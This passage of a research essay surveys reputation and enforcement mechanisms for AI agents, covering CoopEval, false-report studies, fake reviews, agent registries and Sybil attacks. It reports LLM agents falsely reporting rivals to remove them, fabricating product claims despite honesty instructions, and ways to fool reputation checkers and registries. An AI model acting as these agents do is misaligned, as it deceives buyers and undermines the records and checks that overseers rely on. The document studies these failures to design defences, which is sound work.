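The finding of nearly full cooperation also applies only to the models that survived. In the repeated traveller's dilemma, the final population earned 5 points a round, but a GPT-4o agent placed among them would have earned about 2.9. The starting mix also matters, because in the example with the traders, the cheats win even with repetition unless cooperators make up more than a quarter of the population at the start. Tewolde and colleagues tested only equal starting shares. They also let no new strategies enter, and a model trained specifically to exploit the survivors might have undone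 the result.

### What this means for the sceptics

In CoopEval, the more capable agents made better use of outside constraints, whereas the sceptics expect such constraints to fail as agents become more capable. With a mediator, Claude and both versions of Gemini scored between 0.85 and 0.87 and GPT-5.2 scored 0.76, while GPT-4o, the oldest model, scored 0.24. In some cases GPT-4o worked out which option was best but still chose partly at random, to "stay unpredictable".

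The agents also seem to have cooperated for selfish reasons. Tewolde and colleagues used GPT-5.2 to classify the agents' written reasoning, and it most often found appeals to the agent's own payoff and to equilibrium play. A model's written reasoning may not be what drives its choice, but here it fits the behaviour, because nearly all the same models defected when no mechanism gave them a reason to cooperate.

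This counts against the view that calculating agents are bound to cheat, and also against the hope that agents' own good dispositions will make constraints unnecessary. Some reasoning models free ride, and cooperation collapses once prompts name a selfish goal, which suggests that those dispositions give way easily.

But the sceptics' main argument still stands, because no agent in these games could cheat the mechanism itself. Their condition for deterrence multiplies the fine by the chances that somebody checks, notices and collects. Under a CoopEval contract all three chances are 1, since the software monitors every move and transfers every payment. An agent can choose A0 or A1, but it can't hide its choice, forge a history, bribe the mediator or refuse to pay. Also, no model was far enough ahead of the others to do without them. Tewolde lists deceptive opponents and stronger agents exploiting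 weaker ones among the questions still under study.

Agents in CoopEval also have an easier task because they can read exactly what each outcome is worth to both sides. The translator has to estimate how much the bookkeeper values a good letter, whether he would notice a bad one and how many more weeks they will trade. A mistake in any of these estimates could make cheating look worthwhile when it isn't, or the reverse. The games also don't include ordinary work, where an agent might not recognise that it faces a dilemma.

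In CoopEval, by contrast, the agents may have recognised the prisoner's dilemma immediately. Tewolde and colleagues left the games' names out of their prompts, but in a published sample answer, Gemini 3 Flash calls the game a classic prisoner's dilemma and derives the textbook solution. The researchers suspect that the models did best on this game partly because it appears often in training data. All five models date from 2024 or 2025, and newer ones have presumably been trained on even more text about it.

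## Whether records of past conduct can be trusted

In CoopEval, software wrote every history that the agents read, so every entry was true. Real records come from people or programs that saw only part of what happened, sometimes misread it, and may gain by lying about it. Honest mistakes can ruin a reputation system too, though lies are the more obvious danger.

### How one mistake spreads

Ohtsuki and Iwasa found the "leading eight" norms by assuming that everyone has the same opinion of each person. Hilbe, Schmid and colleagues dropped this assumption in *Indirect reciprocity with private, noisy, and incomplete information* (2018). In their simulations, each member of a population privately labels every other member good or bad. Bystanders see 90% of acts, and anyone who sees an act misreads it 5% of the time, mistaking help for a refusal or vice versa.

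Suppose Bob misreads something Ann did and labels her bad. When she next asks him for help, he refuses. Dan, who thinks Ann is good, sees the refusal and labels Bob bad. Eve misread Ann's act just as Bob did, so she thinks he was right to refuse. Dan and Eve now disagree about Bob, although both saw his refusal accurately, and they will also disagree about anyone who helps or refuses him.

*Stern judging*, one of the eight norms, spreads disagreement especially fast. Under this norm, a donor is good if they help a good person or refuse to help a bad one, and bad otherwise. If Ann and Dan disagree about Carol, and Ann acts on her own opinion of Carol, Dan will judge Ann to be bad.

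Let a be the chance that two observers agree about Carol. If they do, they will also agree about Ann's treatment of her unless exactly one of them misreads it, which happens 9.5% of the time. If they disagree about Carol, they will agree about Ann only when exactly one of them misreads her act. The chance that they agree about Ann is therefore

0.905a + 0.095(1 − a).

Starting from complete agreement, this gives 90.5% agreement after one round of judgments, 83% after two and 56% after ten. Agreement levels off at 50%, the rate expected if two people tossed coins. The calculation assumes that everybody sees everything and updates their opinions at the same time, but stern judges in Hilbe and colleagues' simulations also ended up labelling each other at random.

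Under another norm, everybody eventually labelled everybody bad. Four norms, including stern judging, were also too lenient towards cheats. Under these norms, a bad person earns approval by refusing to cooperate with another bad person, so a cheat can earn a good name by doing this to other cheats. Agents who followed these norms considered between 31% and 50% of cheats good.

Hilbe and colleagues then let agents copy others who were doing better. Agents following each norm competed against agents who always helped and agents who never did, and the recipient of help gained five times what the helper gave up. Five of the eight norms sustained no cooperation. The most successful, *consistent standing*, dominated the population 89% of the time, but even then the cooperation rate rarely exceeded 65%.

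This is a serious problem for the view that reputation is enough, since 5% isn't a high error rate for judging someone else's work. But the agents in the model never talk to each other. Hilbe and colleagues suggest that norms that fail in private may work when people share and discuss what they know. The agents in Zhu and colleagues' experiment did so by posting messages for everyone to read.

### Public ratings and second looks

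*The evolution of indirect reciprocity under action and assessment generosity* explains that people always agree about each other's reputations if a central authority assigns them and everyone adopts its judgments. The authority can still misjudge someone, but everyone then shares the mistake, and nobody blames those who refuse to help that person.

Penn's *Designing public institutions that foster cooperation* describes a model by the biologist Joshua Plotkin and two colleagues in which a public rating body can sustain cooperation whatever norm the society uses. People in the model gradually come to rely on the body's ratings instead of their own. In *Exact conditions for evolutionary stability in indirect reciprocity under noise*, Glynatsi, Hilbe and Murase (2025) worked out which norms remain stable under various kinds of error when assessment is public. So a society can cope with errors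 if everyone shares them, but a cheat then has only one judge to fool.

People can also avoid most disagreements without a public body by looking at more than one act before they judge. In *The evolution of private reputations in information-abundant landscapes*, Michel-Mata, Kawakatsu and colleagues (2024) call their best rule "look twice, forgive once". An observer looks at two acts by the same person and labels that person bad only if both look bad.

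Suppose 4% of an honest person's acts look bad and 4% of a cheat's acts look good. An observer who sees one act by each person mislabels each of them 4% of the time. An observer who sees two acts and forgives one that looks bad mislabels the honest person only 0.16% of the time, but lets the cheat pass 7.8% of the time. Seeing two acts and forgiving neither is worse for honest people than seeing one, because it condemns 7.8% of them.

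When error rates were 2%, populations that settled on this rule cooperated more than 99.8% of the time, even with stern judging and private opinions. But the rule can spread only if it is already fairly common, because in a population of cheats, some cheats get good labels and take help without returning it. Schmid, Ekbatani and colleagues (2023) take a related approach in *Quantitative assessment can stabilize indirect reciprocity under imperfect information*, where observers keep a graded score for each person instead of one of two labels.

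More information didn't always help. When the agents in Michel-Mata and colleagues' model could choose how many acts to look at, they usually settled on two, although the model imposed no penalty for looking at more.

A second look at a person's record helps catch mistakes because independent mistakes rarely coincide. It helps less against lies, which often do coincide, since a rival can call all of the person's acts bad and a friend can call them all good.

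### Inflated ratings and bought reviews

The most common false report in human markets is probably an overly generous one. A client who gives a mediocre translator five stars loses nothing, while an honest three might reduce the translator's income and start an argument.

In *Reputation Inflation* (2022), Apostolos Filippas, John Horton and Joseph Golden found that the share of jobs ending with a perfect rating on a large online labour market rose from about a third to about 85% in six years. Better work doesn't explain all of the rise, because written comments of the same tone came with higher scores in later years. Clients were much franker when the platform asked them for a private rating that workers would never see. After the platform began publishing averages of these private ratings, the private ratings started to rise too.

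When ratings are inflated, buyers learn little from a good one. Suppose half of all translators are careful and get a perfect rating 95% of the time, while careless ones get it 75% of the time. A perfect rating then raises the chance that a translator is careful only from 50% to 56%. An imperfect rating lowers it to 17%, so buyers should pay close attention to the few complaints they see. But in the eBay experiment, buyers paid new sellers with one or two negative ratings the same as new sellers with none.

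Some sellers also pay for favorable reviews. In *The Market for Fake Reviews* (2022), Sherry He, Brett Hollenbeck and Davide Proserpio followed about 1,500 Amazon products whose sellers recruited reviewers in private Facebook groups. A reviewer bought the product, posted a five-star review and got the money back from the seller. The products' ratings and sales rose while the sellers were recruiting. To separate the effect of the reviews from other causes, the researchers used a short period in which Amazon deleted far more reviews than usual, and they concluded that the manipulation itself increased sales.

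After sellers stopped recruiting customers to write paid reviews, their products' ratings fell and the share of one-star reviews rose, especially for new products. This suggests that the paid reviews mostly helped bad products. They would have done buyers little harm if they had only helped good products get noticed. The reviewers were real customers who had bought the products, so a check for forged identities would not have caught them.

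### False reports as a weapon

Ye and Steinhardt (2026), in *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, studied reports that can remove a competitor altogether. They ran LLM agents for 15 rounds in three simulated environments:

- In the social media environment, each agent advertises a product and earns a point for every vote its post gets from 64 simulated users. The norms forbid deceptive claims and discriminatory content.
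- In the chatbot environment, two agents answer the same request, and the one that most of five simulated users prefer earns the point. The norms forbid harmful content and breaches of privacy.
- In the fishing environment, agents share a lake whose stock can collapse if they take too much. The norms require sustainable fishing and honest reporting of catches.

Half of the agents in every run were bad. In some runs, the researchers had trained the bad agents on insecure code and bad advice, both unrelated to the three environments. In others, they prompted them, with instructions ranging from winning at all costs to explicitly using reports as a weapon. Any agent could report another for breaking the norms, and an agent that lost its place earned nothing for the rest of the run.

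The simplest rule immediately removed any agent that was reported. The trained bad agents broke the norms much more often than the good ones. In the social media and chatbot environments, the bad agents also filed many false reports against competitors, although they had not been trained to. The rule therefore removed good agents almost as fast as bad ones in those environments.

In the fishing environment, the same bad agents' reports were mostly accurate. Ye and Steinhardt think this is because an agent sharing a lake gains most by removing those who overfish, whereas an agent competing for votes gains by removing any rival. Agents prompted to win at all costs, however, filed so many false reports in the fishing environment that most agents were gone within three rounds.

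Peer review can create the same temptation. *When Reviews Gate Access* (2026) finds that reviewers become competitors when review scores decide who gets access. It also finds that LLM agents sabotage members of their own group in ways a model based on payoffs doesn't predict.

Ye and Steinhardt tried a series of remedies. In "Checked", a small language model examines the target's recent acts and removes the target only if it finds a clear violation. This stops many false reports, but every report requires a check, and an agent whose report fails can file another in the next round without penalty. "Backfire" removes the reporter when a report fails the check. This deters liars, but it punishes honest mistakes as harshly as lies.

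The next version, "RepVote", gives each reporter a reliability score. If an agent has filed v valid reports and f false ones, its score is

(2 + v) / (3 + v + f).

A newcomer starts with a score of 2/3. Each report adds the reporter's score to a total for the target, and the checker examines the target only when that total reaches 2/3. A single report from a newcomer is therefore enough to trigger an examination, while reports from known liars count for less. However, an agent can make false reports and still keep its score up by mixing in true ones.

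Counting each false report three times, by replacing f with 3f, makes this more expensive. But the score of an agent that keeps to a fixed mixture still levels off. If half of its reports are false, its score never falls below 0.25, however many lies it tells. The final version, "EscRepVote", makes each lie count for more than the one before. The first false report counts as 3, the second as 6, the third as 9 and so on, so the score becomes

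(2 + v) / (3 + v + 3(1 + 2 + … + f)).

Take an agent with four valid reports and four false ones:

| False reports count | Score | Reports like this needed for a check | Further valid reports needed to get back to 2/3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equally | 6/11 = 0.55 | 2 | 4 |
| Three times as much | 6/19 = 0.32 | 3 | 20 |
| More each time | 6/37 = 0.16 | 5 | 56 |

The researchers compared the rules by how well they removed bad agents while sparing good ones. A score of 1 means a rule did no better than removing agents at random, and higher scores are better. The table shows six of the twelve settings.

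| | Social media, trained | Chatbot, trained | Fishing, trained | Social media, told to abuse reports | Chatbot, told to abuse reports | Fishing, told to abuse reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove on any report | 1.33 | 1.10 | 3.14 | 0.91 | 0.74 | 0.92 |
| Checked | 1.89 | 1.89 | 3.76 | 1.34 | 1.36 | 0.92 |
| Backfire | 1.95 | 0.72 | 4.23 | 3.00 | 6.83 | 2.45 |
| RepVote | 2.30 | 1.41 | 7.65 | 1.63 | 1.62 | 1.56 |
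| EscRepVote | 2.76 | 2.39 | 4.47 | 1.94 | 1.83 | 2.23 |

EscRepVote came first or second in 11 of the 12 settings. Backfire won more of them outright, five to four, because it does very well against agents that lie constantly and so get removed. But it had the worst result, 0.72 in the chatbot environment with trained agents. Somebody who doesn't know what kind of cheat to expect should probably choose EscRepVote.

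The scoring has a flaw that doesn't show up in the short runs, though. Because the penalties keep growing, the score of anyone who makes occasional mistakes eventually falls. An honest agent that is wrong in 5% of its reports would score 0.68 after 100 reports but only 0.20 after 1,000, when it would carry little more weight than the liar in the example. To prevent this, the scoring would have to stop counting old mistakes.

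Ye and Steinhardt also acknowledge that their environments are simplified, that real agents aren't simply good or bad, and that a clever adversary could attack the language model that checks the reports. A bribed checker would be as damaging. A language model also set the benchmark for what counted as a violation, and it agreed with a more expensive model on 81% to 89% of agents.

### Paying for honesty when nobody sees the truth

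All of these remedies except the simplest need a checker that can tell a true report from a false one, and sometimes nobody can. For example, the clients who read a translator's letters may be the only people who ever know what the letters were like, and in Zhu and colleagues' game such witnesses gained nothing by telling the truth.

In *Eliciting Informative Feedback* (2005), Nolan Miller, Paul Resnick and Richard Zeckhauser proposed *peer prediction*, which pays each witness according to how well their report predicts what another witness will say.

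Suppose half of all translators are careful and never send a bad letter, while 40% of the letters from the careless half are bad. Two clients each rate one letter from the same translator. A client who gets a bad letter knows that the translator is careless, so puts the chance that the other client's letter is good at 60%. A client who gets a good letter puts that chance at 85%.

Simply paying the clients for agreeing wouldn't work. A client with a bad letter would match the other 60% of the time by reporting "good" and only 40% of the time by telling the truth. Peer prediction instead treats each report as a forecast. "Good" stands for a forecast of 85% and "bad" for a forecast of 60%, and the client earns 1 unit minus the square of the forecast's error:

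| | Other client reports "good" | Other client reports "bad" |
|---|---|---|
| **Client reports "good"** | 0.98 | 0.28 |
| **Client reports "bad"** | 0.84 | 0.64 |

If the other client is honest, a client with a bad letter expects 0.76 units from telling the truth and 0.70 from lying. With a good letter, the figures are 0.87 and 0.81. Honesty is therefore an equilibrium even though nobody ever rereads a letter, but its advantage over lying is only about 0.06 units. If the translator offered 1 unit for a good report, the payments would have to be more than 16 times as large to keep the client honest.

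*Theorist Toolbox* (2026) points out two weaknesses. First, a client's own experience has to help predict what others will experience. If bad letters came from random bad days that all translators have equally often, a client who always gave the same report would do at least as well as an honest one. Second, honesty is only one of several equilibria. In the example, two clients who always report "good" earn 0.98 each time, more than the 0.85 they average by being honest, which would bring back inflated ratings. Later schemes try to make the honest equilibrium more robust.

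### Penalties based on complaints

In *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (July 2026), Yang, Wang and colleagues reward the seller for honesty instead of the witness. They simulated a market in which LLM agents wrote listings for products from real brand catalogues. Each agent saw only some of a product's true features and could add claims of its own. Under competitive pressure, between 63% and 80% of the added claims were false, depending on the model, even when the agents were told to be honest.

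The platform in this market never learns which claims are true. It sees only complaints, and some buyers complain by mistake. Its penalty is

loss of reputation = c × (1 + 3.6r) × (complaint rate − 7.5%),

where c sets the overall severity and r is the seller's current reputation, from 0 to 1. Sellers whose complaint rate is below 7.5% lose nothing. An honest seller gets complaints from about 5% of buyers, so this margin protects her. The penalty is heavier for sellers with a good reputation because buyers check their claims less carefully, and so complain less often about the same lie.

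Suppose misled buyers complain 60% of the time. A seller who misleads a fifth of her buyers then gets complaints from 16% of all her buyers, including some she did not mislead, and loses reputation. She could mislead about 4.5% of them without any penalty, because the system tolerates some complaints to avoid punishing honest sellers for unfounded ones.

Under this rule, honest sellers kept all of their sales. A flat penalty with no margin left them with 91%, and three standard ways of turning complaints into a reputation left them with 96%. The rule also did better than the other policies on a combined measure of harm to buyers and honest sellers, for all four models that Yang and colleagues tested.

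But the penalty alone barely changed how much the agents fabricated. They became more honest only when each fall in their rating was also followed by a note telling them to watch their reputation and sales and reconsider anything that might have lowered them, without mentioning honesty. A general note at the same moments had no effect. A version that spelled out the honesty rule made agents more honest even when lying didn't hurt their reputation, which suggests they were obeying the note rather than protecting their sales. When the agents also remembered the lesson, the fabrication rate fell by 57 and 62 percentage points in the two models that had fabricated most, and by 17 and 34 points in the other two.

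These agents lied to make sales but didn't work out unaided that lying was losing them sales. A platform can't add a note to an agent that somebody else runs, though an owner who wants more sales has a reason to add one. Without the note, the penalty can still protect buyers by lowering liars' ratings, which leaves them with fewer customers. Yang and colleagues' comparison of the policies doesn't show how well the penalty works without the note, because every seller in it received the note.

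The complaints in these simulations came from buyers, and mistaken complaints occurred at random. But Ye and Steinhardt's agents would have filed complaints against their rivals. If false complaints raised an honest seller's complaint rate from 5% to 10%, she would cross the threshold and lose reputation. Yang and colleagues leave colluding sellers to future work.

### Testing a shared record against liars

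*Reputation as Community Memory for the Agentic Web* (Chard, Ellerm and colleagues, 2026) describes Cairn, a working reputation service the team built for AI agents. An agent can look up a tool, a data source or another agent before using it, and post a rating from 0 to 1 afterwards. Anything without ratings has a score of 0.5. One rating of 0 lowers this only to 0.46, and it takes six in quick succession to lower it to 0.25, so a single liar can't do much harm. Ratings also lose half their weight every three days, a form of expiry that EscRepVote lacks, but this lets a bad agent recover its score by waiting.

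The researchers tested the scoring in simulations with several kinds of dishonest agent. Some behaved well until they had built up a good record, then gave wrong answers. Cairn detected 95% of these within the simulated period. Others formed cliques whose members gave each other top ratings and everyone else 0, and a third kind slandered all their peers. Cairn worked against both as long as honest raters were in the majority. As slanderers approached half of the population, it suddenly began to classify nearly all the honest agents as dishonest.

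How agents used the scores also affected how accurate the scores were. Chard and colleagues measured how well Cairn identified agents that always gave wrong answers, on a scale where 1 means that it caught all of them with no false alarms. It scored 1.00 when agents chose partners at random and 0.94 when they favoured partners with better ratings. When they refused to deal with anyone below a fixed threshold, it scored 0.07, because nobody dealt with the suspected agents any more and so nobody produced the evidence needed to identify them. This is a problem for the reputation view, whose main punishment is a refusal to deal. A community that wants accurate records has to keep giving badly rated agents some work, or pay somebody to test them.

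Warnings were also harder to find than recommendations. A test on Cairn's real records measured how often a search based on a task description listed the tool or source that an agent had used among the top five results. The rate was 34% for tools and sources with mostly bad ratings and 72% for the others. An agent that finds no warning therefore can't conclude that a tool is safe.

Chard and colleagues also had a language model rate comments by 5,000 agents on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. The ratings had almost no correlation with the agents' "karma", the site's measure of standing. Median karma was 117 for agents with low-quality comments and 116 for agents with high-quality comments. Karma seems to measure popularity, which other agents can give without checking anything. Cairn's ratings contain more information, but they are reliable only while honest raters outnumber dishonest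 ones, and an agent that can open a thousand accounts can create a dishonest majority by itself.

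## Whether an agent can escape its record

A translator with a ruined reputation can return under a new name. This is called *whitewashing*, and it undoes any penalty that works through a record. For example, the law merchant's list of unpaid judgments doesn't deter anyone who can come back a week later unrecognized. How well a record constrains an agent therefore depends on what the agent loses by starting a new one.

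### Why newcomers pay for free names

*The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) studied this problem when the internet had made new names almost free. In its model, traders in a large market meet at random and play the translator's game. Everybody can see each name's full history, but a trader can take a new name at any time, and nobody can tell a returning cheat from a real newcomer.

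If names were permanent, traders could deter cheating by skimping on anyone who had broken the rules in the previous round. When new names are free, a trader can cheat, change her name, and collect 3 every week. The whole market could play grim trigger and stop cooperating after any defection, but then a single mistake or malicious trader would end cooperation permanently.

Under a sturdier convention, when a newcomer meets an established trader, the newcomer does a proper job and the established trader sometimes skimps. By Friedman and Resnick's formula, in a large market at δ = 0.8, the established trader has to skimp in about 69% of these meetings. A newcomer then averages 0.89 units in her first week, less than the 1 unit she would have had without trading, and 2.14 in each later week. An established trader who cheats and then starts again gains 1 unit from cheating but loses 1.25 units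 the following week. There is an 80% chance of a following week, so she gains nothing on average.

Over an average stay of five weeks, each trader earns 9.4 units instead of 10. The loss is small, but honest newcomers bear it in their first week, and those who leave early never recover it. Friedman and Resnick proved that no equilibrium does much better in a large market where people occasionally make mistakes. Established traders have to be noticeably better off than newcomers, or they would cheat and start again under a new name. As long as names are free, only treating newcomers badly can create that difference.

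### The price of a new name

The market could instead trust newcomers and charge a fee, F, for each name. A trader who has already paid compares honest trade with cheating once, paying for a new name if there is another week, and then trading honestly. Honesty is at least as good when

2/(1 − δ) ≥ 3 + δ[2/(1 − δ) − F].

Since 2/(1 − δ) is the same as 2 + 2δ/(1 − δ), this simplifies to 2 ≥ 3 − δF, or

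F ≥ 1/δ.

At δ = 0.8 the fee must be at least 1.25, more than the 1 unit she gains by cheating, because she might leave before she needs another name. The dues also came to 1.25, so they amount to an entry fee in the form of bad treatment. But dues are wasteful, because an established trader who skimps saves 1 unit of effort and deprives the newcomer of 2, while a fee only moves money from one person to another.

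An honest newcomer gains 1 unit per week from trade, or 5 in total at δ = 0.8, so she will pay the fee of 1.25 to join. The fee is worth paying if δ is at least one half, the same threshold as for two traders who keep their names. If only a fraction q of cheating is recorded, the fee must rise to 1/(δq) to deter it. When one bad letter in four is recorded, the fee is 5 units, which equals her total gain from trade, so joining is no longer worthwhile.

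Fees work badly when some traders are much richer than others. Friedman and Resnick give an example in which losing a unit of money matters only a hundredth as much to rich traders as to poor ones, and δ is 0.9. A fee of 1.11 would deter the poor from cheating, but deterring the rich takes a fee of 111, and a poor trader gains only 10 from a whole career of honest trade. Any fee that keeps the rich honest therefore shuts out the poor. A refundable deposit is easier on honest traders who can raise the money, but someone has to decide who forfeits it.

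### One agent, many names

A cheat can also use many names at once. John Douceur, then a researcher at Microsoft, called this a *Sybil attack* in *The Sybil Attack* (2002). He asked how a computer on a network could tell whether two strangers are separate parties when no trusted authority vouches for them.

One method is to set each stranger a task that takes most of a machine's capacity, such as a hard puzzle with a time limit. But an attacker with 1,000 times the power of the weakest honest machine can pass the test under 1,000 names. If the tests don't all happen at the same time, even a weak machine can pass any number of times, using a new name each time.

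Having members vouch for newcomers doesn't solve the problem. If three accepted names are enough to admit a fourth, an attacker who obtains three can admit as many more as it wants. An attacker who starts with none can still gain many if honest members test strangers at different times. If there are 1,000 such members and any ten can admit a name, even the weakest machine can pass ten members' tests at a time, using a new name for each group, and end up with 100 names. Douceur concluded that only a trusted authority can reliably establish distinct identities in a large system.

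This is why counting raters fails when names are free. Cairn, the reputation service for AI agents, worked only while honest raters were in the majority. In a market with 1,000 honest raters, an attacker needs just over 1,000 names to outnumber them, which would cost about 1,250 units at 1.25 units per name. In a market with 20 honest raters, it would cost only about 26. The fee that deters whitewashing reflects what a trader gains from one bad letter, so it may be far too low to stop someone from buying enough names to outnumber a market's honest raters.

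Another approach lets an attacker create many names but limits what they can gain. In *AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026), each agent extends a limited amount of credit to agents it trusts, and a payment to a stranger has to follow a chain of these credits. Suppose honest agents have extended two credits of 10 units each to a cheat's names. The cheat can create thousands more names that trust each other without limit, but honest agents still can't have more than 20 units at risk with the whole group at any time. If a buyer reports bad service, the credit behind that payment is permanently lost.

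Zhang and colleagues tested a prototype on a trust network based on Ethereum transactions, and the amount at risk stayed within the limit with up to 10,000 fake identities. However, the design still relies on an authority and an entry fee, although to a lesser degree. It starts from a set of agents that everyone assumes to be honest, and a new provider has to pay a fee to get its first credit from one of them.

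### Copies, sales and replacements

Unlike a person, a software agent can keep its name while everything that does the work is replaced. Suppose a translation agent has 500 good ratings and its owner switches to a cheaper model. If the next ten translations are all rated bad, 98% of the agent's ratings are still good. A market could erase the record after every change, but then owners of well-rated agents would have a reason not to fix faults, and a cheat could clear a bad record by rewording a prompt.

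If an owner runs a thousand copies of an agent under separate names and a client catches one cheating, the other 999 keep clean records, although they would have done the same. A waiting period for new names is also a weak deterrent. A human translator might not start again under a new name if it meant a month without work, but an agent's owner can register a thousand names in advance and use them once the wait is over. An owner who merges a good agent with a bad one can keep whichever name has the better record.

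Owners can also sell their names, which isn't always harmful. Friedman and Resnick cite work by the economist Steven Tadelis in which traders stay honest until they retire because they can sell a good name when they leave. If a new name costs 1.25, a clean old one might sell for about as much, so a translator in her last week would lose more by cheating than the 1 unit she would gain. But the buyer may be a cheat who wants the name for one large job that nobody would give a newcomer.

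### What a record should attach to

A record attached to the model would combine the conduct of agents that behave very differently. GPT-4o, for example, cooperated far less when prompted to maximise its own points than when given no stated goal. One operator's reckless prompt would also damage every other business that used the same model.

An agent's full configuration (its model, prompt, tools and memory) is a better guide to what it will do next, but it is also the easiest thing to change. A rule that treats each configuration as a new agent is as brittle as CliqueBot, the program that stopped cooperating because of one extra blank line.

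An operator, the person or firm that runs the agent, changes less often and can respond to a penalty by choosing a better model or supervising it more closely. The owner, who collects the profits and can replace the operator, may be a different party. A record meant to deter misconduct should probably follow whoever makes these choices and profits from them, while one meant to predict behaviour must also include the configuration. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) proposes a similar approach, an identity that links the operator, the model or software version, the authority to spend money, the permitted tasks and the evidence of past behaviour.

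*The Agent Economy* (2026) takes the opposite approach. Its agents have identities that don't depend on any human sponsor, and they can pledge their reputations as collateral, so an agent that defaults on a debt damages its own score. But a reputation is worth no more as collateral than it would cost to replace. If an agent can build an equally good one for 5 units, it has little reason to repay a debt of 50.

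A record also has to specify which work it covers. Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026), in *AgentReputation*, argue that competence at one task doesn't carry over to another, and that a single score hides the difference. They imagine two agents competing to audit the security of a financial program that handles $10 million. One has completed 500 debugging jobs with a 92% success rate, according to automated tests. The other has completed 50 debugging jobs and 30 security audits, and expert reviewers judged 85% of the audits successful. An overall score would favour the first agent, but there is much better evidence that the second can do this job.

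Their proposed framework gives each agent a separate "reputation card" for each type of task, and gives more weight to stricter checks and recent work. They haven't yet built or tested it. With separate cards, even an honest agent would start without a record on each new type of task. An agent that is good at debugging may not be good at auditing, but one that faked its debugging results might also fake an audit, so it shouldn't start auditing with a clean card.

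### Live registries

The largest experiment with public records for AI agents is ERC-8004, a standard that De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis (2025) proposed for Ethereum, a public ledger that no single company controls. Its identity registry gives an agent a number that leads to a description of its services, its reputation registry stores feedback from clients, and its validation registry is for independent checks of the agent's work, such as repeating a job or verifying a cryptographic proof.

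The identity and reputation registries went live in January 2026. Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, collected everything in them up to 13 May on three ledgers, Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain and Base. They found no working validation registry on any of the three. Each identity is a token that its owner can transfer, and the owner can also change the description it links to, so the registry allows both sales and replacements.

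| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered identities | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Identities with a valid description and a declared service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Accounts that left feedback | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Feedback accounts flagged as Sybils | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents with no feedback left after removing flagged accounts | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
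| Median cost of raising an agent's average rating above 90 | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

Most of these identities are placeholders. On Ethereum, owners created almost half of them in batches of up to 182. The first draft of the standard let a client leave feedback only after the agent had authorised it. In the live version, anyone except the agent's owner or its authorised operators can leave feedback, and an owner can get round this rule by opening another account. On each ledger, at least 98.7% of feedback came with no evidence that the reviewer had paid the agent or given it a task.

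Xiong and colleagues flagged accounts as Sybils when their first funds came from a common source, directly or through other accounts. A common source suggests that accounts are Sybils but doesn't prove it, since a platform might open accounts for many separate customers. But the largest groups also moved from agent to agent with the same scores and labels, which looks automated. Some of the flagged feedback was unfavorable. On BNB Smart Chain, flagged feedback typically lowered the average rating by about 9 points among agents that also had unflagged feedback.

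The designers of ERC-8004 never meant the raw average to serve as a trust score, and they expect other services to filter out bad reviewers. Xiong and colleagues reply that those services would still be working from the same unreliable feedback. Little money is at stake so far. The median agent on Base had received about $0.70 in payments, and the study didn't measure whether anyone lost money through a false rating. It also didn't measure whitewashing, and there seem to be no figures on how often badly rated agents return under new names.

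Requiring proof of payment with each review would remove a lot of junk, but an owner can pay one of its own accounts from another and lose only the transaction charge. Xiong and colleagues also recommend limiting the influence of each party instead of each account, which brings back the problem of finding out who controls an account.

The registries have kept growing anyway. Zhang and colleagues report more than 550,000 identities by October 2026, when ERC-8004 was still a proposed standard. The commercial dashboard ASPERN showed 941,317 that month, of which 22% had a readable description. The gap between the two totals is a reason to treat both with caution.

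DNSid, a proposal from a division of the domain-registry company Identity Digital, would tie each agent's identity to an existing domain name so that others can see who is responsible for it. According to *Vint Cerf wants to give AI agents an identity* (Constantin, 2026), the company has submitted the design to the internet's main standards body, and Cerf, who helped design the internet, has joined its advisory council. The design relies on the kind of authority Douceur thought necessary. But an operator can buy another domain name, so the proposal helps against whitewashing only if somebody checks who owns each domain or clients distrust new ones.

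### Privacy and entry

The surest defence against whitewashing is to make everyone trade under their legal name, but some people have good reasons not to. Friedman and Resnick mention online support groups for people with AIDS, who might suffer if their employers or neighbours found out. A business may also not want competitors to see which agents it hires. Everything on the ledgers is public, which is why Xiong and colleagues could trace the funding of reviewers. A client of ERC-8004 can revoke feedback, but the ledger keeps it, marked as revoked, so a mistaken accusation stays visible.

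Friedman and Resnick propose a *once-in-a-lifetime* pseudonym as a compromise. An issuer checks who a person is and certifies one name for them in each market, without learning what the name is. They compare this to signing a sealed envelope with carbon paper inside, which copies the signature onto a letter the issuer never reads. The person can then trade without revealing who they are, but can't get a second certificate for the same market. Other traders treat anyone without a certificate as badly as they used to treat newcomers, but spare honest newcomers who have one.

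A program has no lifetime in this sense, so the issuer would have to certify the program's operator, and all the operator's agents in a market would share one record. That would stop an operator from abandoning one bad copy and carrying on with the rest. But one person can set up several companies, so the issuer would also need to know who owns each one.

These certificates still leave a real beginner without a history. Chishti and colleagues suggest larger deposits, demonstration tasks or low-risk trial work, all of which burden a beginner more than an established agent. Certificates also don't guarantee privacy. If a new name appears in the market just after an issuer signs an envelope, the issuer can guess who is behind the name, so Friedman and Resnick advise people to wait a random length of time before using their certificates.

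## Who keeps the enforcers honest

Most of the arrangements described so far depend on somebody whose honesty the theory takes for granted. The issuer of once-in-a-lifetime names could sell a second certificate to anyone willing to pay, but is assumed not to. Likewise, the law merchant takes no bribes, the mediator follows its published policy, and the witnesses in Zhu and colleagues' game report truthfully although they gain nothing by it. If these enforcers are self-interested too, somebody has to give them a reason to do their jobs, and that person also needs a reason. The dispute is about whether self-interest can support enforcement at every level, or whether some people have to be honest without a reward.

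### Who pays for punishment

Suppose the translator skimps on the letters of ten clients. Taking her to court would cost 3 units and make her do a proper job, which is worth 2 units to each client. Together the clients would gain 20 units at a cost of 3, but a client who sues alone would pay 3 to gain 2. Even if suing cost only 1 unit, each client would do better if another client sued, so they might all wait.

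A client who deals honestly but leaves the suing to others is a *second-order free rider*. The clients could agree to punish anyone who doesn't pay a share of the legal costs, but that punishment also takes effort, so the same problem recurs. Refusing to deal with a cheat saves effort, so it avoids this problem. But clients can refuse only if somebody has gone to the trouble of telling them about the cheat.

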